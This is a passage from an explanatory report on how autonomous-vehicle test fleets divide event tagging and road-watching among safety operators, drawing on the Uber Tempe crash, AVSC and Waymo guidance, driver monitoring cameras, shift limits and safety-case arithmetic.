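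Software updates also limit how long such accounts stay useful. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of customers who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving, stopped recruiting at 17 people because new interviews had stopped producing new information and because updates over several months could have left participants describing different versions. Differences between versions are a greater concern with test operators, whose cars change more often and who may be recalling several years of work.

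Caplinger and another Uber operator, Flavio Beltran, lost their jobs over photos they said they would never have taken if a second person had been in the car. Beltran had designed the company's own poster warning against phone use. Like the men who spoke to CityLab, they had a reason to share the blame with their employer, but their explanation is plausible. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and that it could not give investigators records of whether or when it had checked for phone use. An operator in another car happened to be passing when Beltran took his picture.

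### Warnings to managers

Some employees objected to single-operator crews before the crash. Fortune (2018), citing a New York Times report from that March, wrote that Uber had gone ahead with the change despite their safety concerns. Barentine told Wired that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about working alone combined with the number of miles operators had to cover.

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, gave the most specific warning. On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, he emailed executives and lawyers to ask them to put a second operator back in every car and cut the size of the fleet. He wrote that accidents routinely damaged the cars, usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology, and that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

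Miller's rate implies about 14 incidents in a month, while the NTSB counted only 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode over roughly a year and a half. Both counts could be right, because Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes. His email therefore doesn't establish that operators or the automation failed 14 times that February.

However, the email is stronger evidence of what managers knew than the interviews are, because Miller wrote it before the pedestrian's death. Kelley told CityLab "We saw this coming" afterward, when hindsight could have made earlier doubts seem firmer than they were.

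In the warnings quoted in these accounts, employees objected to working alone, the mileage and poor training, but did not mention tagging. Tagging may have seemed minor beside those problems, particularly if it took only a few seconds an hour, or the reporters may not have asked about it. A developer could ask its operators which events they leave untagged and when they delay tagging, then compare their answers with the tablet's log and the video from the same drives.

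## Guidance and fleet practice: ways to separate recording from watching

The employees who objected to Uber's one-person crews wanted a colleague back in the car. Twenty months after the crash in Tempe, an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, recommended the same for early testing. Its voluntary practice (AVSC, 2019) gives the person in the driver's seat the "sole responsibility" of keeping the vehicle safe while the ADS drives. Taken literally, this means that person can't tag events. Engineers still need the records, so a fleet that follows this advice has to get them from another person, by another method or at another time.

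No study described here compared these arrangements with touch tagging in a moving test car. Support for each comes from experiments with similar tasks, investigators' reasoning and fleets' accounts of their own practice.

### A second person who tags

AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, which it defines as demonstrating a prototype in the conditions where it will operate. The operator concentrates on safety, and a co-driver helps to monitor the system and the surroundings. The practice calls for a clear division of labour, but either person must be free to raise a concern. An operator who sees something worth recording can say so, and the co-driver writes it down. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), from the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), describes a similar arrangement in British trials, with a safety driver and a test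 assistant in each vehicle.

Having a colleague record events keeps the operator's eyes on the road and produces the fullest record. It should also provide a second pair of eyes, the loss of which was the NTSB's main reason for criticising Uber's change to lone operators. But *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022), which sets out how a developer can prevent, monitor and reduce fatigue during testing, reports that in Waymo's experience a second person did not protect against fatigue well enough without other measures.

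A colleague in the passenger seat faces forward, so they can't see the operator's face properly, and they may be busy with other work. Operators told Waymo that they took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report someone they felt close to. They also tended to time their extra breaks to suit the other person. Some assumed they were fine until their colleague said otherwise, so they paid less attention to their own condition. Colleagues whose only job was to watch the operator also had trouble staying alert.

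These findings come from Waymo's early investigations and staff discussions, and Favaro and colleagues give no figures for them. Waymo also has a financial interest in showing that one person can do the job, since its framework lets qualified operators work alone on certain software releases. Still, the social pressures are believable, and they could affect how operators handle hazards as well as fatigue. For example, an operator who expects a colleague to call out a pedestrian may look a little less carefully.

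As a rough calculation, suppose a lone operator misses 5 percent of hazards. A colleague who watches the road half the time, and speaks up soon enough for half of the hazards they see, would catch a quarter of the misses and reduce the total to 3.75 percent. That gain of 1.25 percentage points is about four times the 0.3 percent estimated earlier for six touch tags an hour. But if the colleague's presence raises the operator's own misses from 5 to 6.7 percent, the gain disappears.

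The colleague also has to notice the hazard, speak and be understood before the operator can react. In Tempe, a shouted warning would have taken up some of the time the operator had to respond. A colleague probably helps more by noticing problems that last a while, such as a phone in the operator's hand, than by spotting a hazard in the last two seconds before a crash.

### Spoken notes and a single button

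A lone operator can speak a note aloud for someone to transcribe later. In the experiments with added tasks, spoken tasks did less harm than visual ones, and brief questions helped people keep watching. Waymo's framework treats some of this work as protection against fatigue. Operators can choose to comment on the driving, label objects or behaviour, and rate how well the car drives.

When an operator has not interacted with the car for a while, the software can play a prompt. This might be a question about the current driving conditions, which the operator answers by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. Operators may ignore any prompt, and must be able to when safety requires it. If they miss one, the software can repeat it, and a second miss can lead to a call from support staff or an alert in the car.

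AVSC wants to remove every task except watching, while Waymo expects that a moderate amount of extra work will help operators watch. Waymo's view has some experimental support, but Favaro and colleagues provide no results from their own fleet on whether commenting or labelling works. For prompts, they cite earlier research that found benefits, but acknowledge that those benefits don't last long. They also don't specify whether operators label by voice or by touch, which strongly affects where operators look.

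Besides the distraction of composing them, spoken notes have practical problems. Speech recognition will make mistakes, and if the software requires the operator to check the text on a screen, speaking loses its main advantage, which is that the operator can keep watching the road. A lone operator talking to a recorder could also talk over an audible warning. Saying a short word while driving and giving a full description later would avoid most of these problems.

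A single button like Nvidia's does almost the same job, with the operator adding the details after parking. Because the operator presses the button after the event, the reviewer has to look at the seconds before the press. The air traffic experiment, in which clicking on aircraft kept people alert, offers some indirect support for marking events this way.

The tagging button needs careful placement. Waymo's operators can end automated driving by pressing a dedicated button on the steering wheel. If a fleet put a tagging button beside such a control, an operator might press the wrong one and switch off the automation, or tag an event when they meant to take over. A developer could test for these mistakes in a parked car before using the design on the road.

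### Automatic capture and notes made later

The team in Munich showed that a fleet can find its disengagements in the vehicle data without the driver's help. Developers have other reasons to keep detailed data. In 2020, AVSC issued a separate practice on what automated vehicles should record for reconstructing crashes and investigating system performance.

Automatic capture takes no attention from the operator, and software can record more than disengagements by saving a clip whenever the car brakes hard or swerves. These triggers still miss oddities such as a car waiting too long at an empty junction.

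A log can also record unintended takeovers. Favaro and colleagues give the example of an operator bumping the accelerator when the car hits a pothole. The car sounds an alert when control changes, and it can sound a second one if the operator seems not to have noticed. The software determines this from the car's speed, how the operator took control, and what they did before and after. The same information could help engineers separate accidental disengagements from deliberate ones without asking anyone.

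Waymo's design can also withhold the second alert in an emergency, because it might distract someone who is taking control. The same reasoning applies to tagging prompts such as Uber's, which a fleet could delay until the car has stopped.

Operators can avoid the conflict between recording and watching by leaving all recording until the car is parked. Stopping at a red light is not enough, because the car may move off before the operator has finished, as happened to the Uber operator who was still typing on his phone. Pulling over is safer but uses up test time. With six events an hour and an assumed two minutes per stop, the car would be parked for a fifth of each hour.

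Recording events after the drive costs less. AVSC already asks crews to discuss each trip with engineers, log problems with the ADS and document unplanned interventions. Operators may forget events by then, as the pink bear study suggested, but a time mark from a button or a captured clip would help them recall each one.

### A remote colleague who records

The second person can work remotely. TRL wrote its report to help trials move both the safety driver's and the test assistant's work to remote operators. Moving only the assistant would be a smaller change, because the safety driver would still be in the driver's seat, ready to brake. The assistant would watch live video, mark events and perhaps ask the safety driver about them over the radio.

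One assistant could then serve several cars. Assuming each car produces six events an hour and each event takes a minute to record, five cars would keep the assistant busy for half of every hour, and about half of all events would arrive while the assistant was still recording another. The delay in recording them would be harmless if the system saved the video, but in that case the assistant might as well record the events after the drive.

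The remaining advantage of working live is that the assistant can ask the operator what happened while it is fresh, and the questions could also relieve boredom. But a passenger can see a difficult junction coming and stop talking, whereas a remote assistant with a delayed or narrow view may not see it in time. The remote assistant also can't feel how hard the car braked, and loses everything if the connection fails. Someone in the passenger seat is a better safeguard because they can shout without delay.

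### One event recorded three ways

If the car brakes hard for a plastic bag and then drives on without the operator intervening, an automatic log of disengagements won't include the event. The table compares three ways to record it. The times in seconds, the minute for the later note, the wage of $30 an hour and the rate of six events an hour are all assumed. The table also assumes the low-end response margin of 1.2 seconds from the Tempe calculation.

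| Arrangement | Eyes off the road | Dangerous seconds | Information kept | Extra staff cost per event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touch tag by a lone operator | 3 seconds | 1.8 | Time and type of event | None |
| Button, with a note after the drive | 0.5 seconds | 0 | Time, plus what the operator remembers later | $0.50 |
| Second person in the car | 0 | 0 | Time and a full description made at once | $5 |

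The button provides most of the benefit of a second person at a tenth of the price. It records the moment as precisely as the touch tag, and the operator can explain in a later note that the bag was drifting rather than lying still. A colleague's description should be better, because the colleague can write it within seconds and ask the operator what they saw.

How these costs compare depends on how often there is an event to record. A second person costs $30 an hour regardless. At 60 events an hour, writing the notes later would take an hour of paid time for every hour of driving, so the two arrangements would cost the same. At one event every two hours, the second person costs $60 per event. A fleet with mature software would find that hard to justify for recording alone, so it would have to justify a second person on safety grounds.

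The comparison also depends heavily on the three-second look. A touch tag that took one second would create no dangerous seconds either. That speed seems possible for a large icon in a familiar place, but a developer would have to time its operators to find out.

### Cameras that watch the operator

A driver monitoring system can limit how long an operator looks away from the road, though it can't make tagging itself safer. AVSC recommends some form of monitoring and recording for every test operator, with warnings based on alertness, gaze, head position and hands. It wants developers to use mature monitoring technology so that they aren't testing the monitoring system and the car at the same time.

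In the version Favaro and colleagues describe, a camera faces the operator and software tracks the eyes, eyelids and head. When the software detects fatigue or distraction, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends the video to several people elsewhere, who independently rate the operator's drowsiness on a five-level scale. These raters also check a regular sample of all operators, without knowing which clips the software has flagged. If a rater sees serious fatigue during a routine check, a supervisor steps in immediately and the other raters confirm the judgement afterwards.

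The Tempe figures give an idea of what such a camera might have done. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact. An alarm after three seconds would have left her about three seconds, and with the reaction time assumed earlier, she would have braked 1.5 to 2 seconds before impact. By the distance calculation, full braking had to start about 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car would have stopped in time. By the NTSB's stricter figure, stopping in time would have been borderline at best. An alarm after four seconds would have been too late by either figure.

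The larger benefit would have come earlier. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down seven times, for at least three seconds each time. A supervisor who received seven alerts in that period could have called her or told her to stop.

Touch tagging interferes with this kind of protection. If each tag takes a three-second look, six tags an hour would set off the same alarm 48 times in eight hours of driving. The fleet could raise the threshold, but the alarm would then miss looks it is meant to catch. It could instead ignore looks at the tablet, but an operator could then stare at the map without setting off the alarm. Operators who hear an alarm every time they tag an event will also learn to disregard it. A strict threshold is practical if operators can record events while watching the road.

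Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose the software checks for drowsiness every minute of an eight-hour shift and wrongly flags an alert operator in 0.5 percent of checks, or 2.4 times per shift. If operators become dangerously drowsy in one shift in ten and the software catches 90 percent of those cases, fewer than one alarm in 25 is genuine. These assumed rates show why Waymo has people check what the software flags.

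The raters also have a vigilance task, since they watch many alert people to find a few drowsy ones. Mixing flagged clips with routine ones may help, because the raters would see drowsy people more often.

In TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review*, people involved with driver monitoring systems reported that the cameras had become much better within two to three years, partly because developers had far more data to train the software. This is their opinion, not a measured error rate, so a fleet would still need to measure how often the system fails with its own operators, at night and when they wear sunglasses.

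Another way to reduce false alarms is to monitor the car's situation on the road as well as the driver's eyes. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, had 91 students drive or supervise a simulated car while they did a memory task on a laptop. In some groups, the students drove and the automation took over when they looked away for too long. In others, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. Adding this second condition reduced unnecessary takeovers without making the driving less safe, and the students liked it better.

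A test fleet would have trouble copying this idea, because the condition works only if the car can recognise danger, and the operator is there for the times when it can't. In Tempe, the software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a monitor that relied on it would have treated most of that last look as harmless. A fleet could instead decide when to apply a stricter limit using information that doesn't depend on the ADS, such as speed or a map of junctions and crossings.

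In the same experiment, students who supervised the automation looked away more, and failed to respond to more hazards, than those who drove themselves, with or without the backup. Those with a hand on the wheel responded better than those with their hands off. Each simulated drive lasted under three minutes, too short for boredom to explain the results. The Volvo experiment found no such benefit from reminders to hold the wheel, so the value of Uber's hovering-hands rule remains uncertain.

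### Satisfying the camera

Operators can learn what a monitoring system measures, as the Tesla drivers did within a month. If a camera sounds an alarm after three seconds of looking away, a test operator could look down for 2.9 seconds, look up for one, and repeat. The alarm would never sound, though the operator would spend 74 percent of the time looking away. If the operator had to look up within 1.2 seconds of a hazard appearing, they would look up too late for 44 percent of hazards that appeared at random moments. A system that also adds up the time spent looking away over the past minute would detect this pattern.

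It's harder to detect an operator whose eyes are on the road but whose mind isn't, as with the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view. The prompts that Favaro and colleagues describe test a little more than the camera can, because the operator has to know something about the traffic to answer, but operators could also learn to answer them without much thought. Waymo may vary the timing of the prompts so that experienced operators can't predict them.

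A fleet could also watch for a drop in tagging. Waymo's software sends a prompt after a long gap in interaction, measured in time or distance. But a quiet road produces the same gap as an inattentive operator. Comparing the operator's tags with those of other crews on the same route at the same hour would distinguish the two cases, at least on a loop that many cars drive every day.

Trucks may need their own version of these measures. Waymo excluded its commercial trucks from the framework because federal rules on driver fatigue and hours apply to them. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) studied test-driver monitoring in automated trucks by reviewing the literature and available technology, interviewing people in the industry, and running road tests. VTTI's *ADS Trucking CONOPS Final Report* includes this monitoring among eight main topics for trucking fleets, with others such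 as inspection and insurance.

### Breaks, shifts and video review

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route, the maturity of the system and how rested the operator is. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test operators and refers developers to the limits in other jobs. US rules limited airline pilots to eight or nine hours of flying, cargo truck drivers to 11 hours of driving, and railway staff to 12 hours of work. These jobs are only loosely comparable to test operation, because a truck driver steers the whole time and a pilot usually has longer to respond than a person watching a car approach a crossing.

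Two hours looks long given the vigilance experiments, as does Uber's limit after the crash. Similar evidence comes from a Google trial in 2012 and 2013, in which employees who had not worked on the company's early freeway system supervised it after two hours of training. Some used their phones or other devices, and some fell asleep. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11 percent of those under 15 minutes.

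Part of that gap arises because a longer session gives more chances for a lapse. If lapses came at a constant rate, and we assume typical sessions of 10 and 40 minutes, 11 percent in the short sessions would imply about 37 percent in the long ones. With a constant rate, the observed 66 percent would require the long sessions to last about nine times as long as the short ones. So people probably became more careless as the drive went on. They were ordinary employees, not trained operators, and they had no duty to record anything.

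If both members of a two-person crew are trained to take the driver's seat, they can swap seats every half hour without losing test time, whereas a lone operator who follows AVSC's schedule spends about 11 percent of each cycle on breaks. With swapping, each person would also spend part of the shift tagging events and part of it watching the road.

Waymo's framework adds a short survey when operators start or resume supervising. They rate their sleepiness over the last five minutes on a nine-point scale, and Waymo suggests an extra break and then a second survey for anyone who scores six or more. Waymo advises against using the answers to judge performance, since people would then claim to be more alert than they are. Supervisors can also move a tired operator to other work. When start times change between shifts, schedulers can move them later rather than earlier, which is easier on sleep.

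Fleets can use recorded video to check whether these measures work. AVSC says a fleet whose monitoring gives no live warnings should review its recordings periodically. Even a small random sample would very likely have shown the Tempe operator looking down. She did so for about a third of the time the car was moving, so a reviewer who checked ten random moments from that time would have found her looking down in three or four on average, and would have had a 98 percent chance of finding at least one.

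The review has to have consequences, though. The Google employees knew the company was monitoring them, but all of them had shown clear inattention by the end of the trial.

### What the guidance says about duties and crews

AVSC's "sole responsibility" wording is the clearest statement in the guidance against combining tagging with watching, but it isn't quite a ban. The practice has crews take notes during a trip and suggests that the operator and co-driver discuss what to include. It doesn't specify who should take notes when the operator is alone. It also refers to a separate team that reviews unusual events "flagged during a trip", so someone in the car has to flag them.

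| Subject | AVSC's practice | Waymo's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra tasks while the ADS drives | Safe operation is the operator's sole responsibility | Operators may comment, label and rate the driving |
| Crew size | At least two people in early-stage testing | Two people for new operators; one for qualified operators on some releases |
| Conversation | Only about safe operation while the car is moving | Conversation is one possible remedy for fatigue |
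| Monitoring | Camera or similar, with live warnings or later review | Camera with live alerts, plus human raters |

AVSC and Waymo differ in their advice on conversation. AVSC limits talk in a moving car to matters of safe operation, which would exclude the general-knowledge questions that helped people detect hazards in Mishler and Chen's experiment. This rule makes sense on a busy street, but on an empty road it may rule out useful conversation. Waymo lists conversation, singing and changes of music among the ways to help a tired operator, although some of these are meant for breaks.

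SAE substantially updated its standard J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, in December 2020 to incorporate AVSC's practice. The two documents therefore give much of the same advice, but they are not independent support for it. Favaro and colleagues object to the SAE standard's suggestion that operators of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. A more capable car gives operators less to do, so in Waymo's view fatigue and complacency may need more attention at that stage. Favaro and colleagues also find that J3018 and PAS 1884, the specification for safety operators from the British standards body BSI, had addressed fatigue with little more than short mentions of driver monitoring.

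AVSC recommends two people for early-stage testing, when the car makes frequent mistakes and there is a lot to record. As the software improves, the recommendation no longer applies and there is less to record, but staying alert becomes harder. AVSC acknowledges this, warning that operators of mature systems must keep watching for longer between failures. A fleet that removes the second person because there is less to record would do so when the operator may most need company.

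Public rules have given less guidance on how to divide the work. As NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that 21 states had no regulations on testing these vehicles. Federal guidance only "encouraged" developers to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was reasonable and appropriate. California's 2026 rules are stricter about watching the road, but they let the developer decide how to handle tagging.

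The NTSB urged the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage every state to require a plan for managing crashes and operator inattentiveness. It also wanted states to have a group of experts assess the plan before granting a permit. The group would need a way to judge whether a plan was good enough.

### A safety case for the operator

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk proposed one in 2019 for human supervision of road tests. A developer making such a case for an operator who also tags events would have to support several claims:

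- The ADS fails in ways that a person can notice and correct in the time available.
- The operator is usually watching when it fails, including just after an event worth tagging.
- The operator recognises the failure and reacts within the response margin.
- The reaction makes the situation safer, so a sudden swerve doesn't cause a different crash.

The software and the operator have to be judged together, because the rate of uncorrected failures is the ADS's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the operator misses. The following numbers are assumed.

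| Situation | Failures that need the operator | Share missed | Uncorrected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early software | 1 per 1,000 miles | 3% | 1 per 33,000 miles |
| Better software, equally attentive operator | 1 per 10,000 miles | 3% | 1 per 333,000 miles |
| Better software, bored operator | 1 per 10,000 miles | 15% | 1 per 67,000 miles |
| Better software, very inattentive operator | 1 per 10,000 miles | 40% | 1 per 25,000 miles |

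Software that is ten times better makes the test only twice as safe if the operator becomes bored, and more dangerous than before if the operator almost stops watching. A developer therefore can't assume that evidence about its operators from one stage of testing applies to the next.

The share of failures that operators miss is the hardest number to obtain. AVSC advises against deliberately causing faults on public roads, so a developer would have to stage them on a closed course or in a simulator. If operators caught all of 100 staged failures, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate was below about 3 percent. Showing that it was below 1 percent would take about 300 failures without a miss. Operators on a closed course expect something to happen, so they would probably do better there than on a route they had driven dozens of times. Staging a few failures late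 in a long and otherwise ordinary session would reduce this problem.

Measuring the effect of tagging in the same way would be impractical. If operators missed 3 percent of failures without tagging and 4 percent with it, a developer would need about 5,300 staged failures in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The developer would do better to measure the steps that lead to a miss. It can use cameras and tablet logs to measure how long operators look away for each tag, how often they look away for more than two seconds, and what the traffic was like when they chose to do so. It can use staged hazards to test how quickly operators react once they look back, and whether describing an event aloud slows them down.

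The case would hold only for the duties the developer had tested. AVSC asks crews to repeat their pre-trip procedures whenever the crew, vehicle or trip changes. A change in who does the recording calls for at least as much care. When Uber moved tagging from the passenger seat to the driver's seat, it could no longer use evidence from two-person crews to judge how well the person at the wheel would watch the road.
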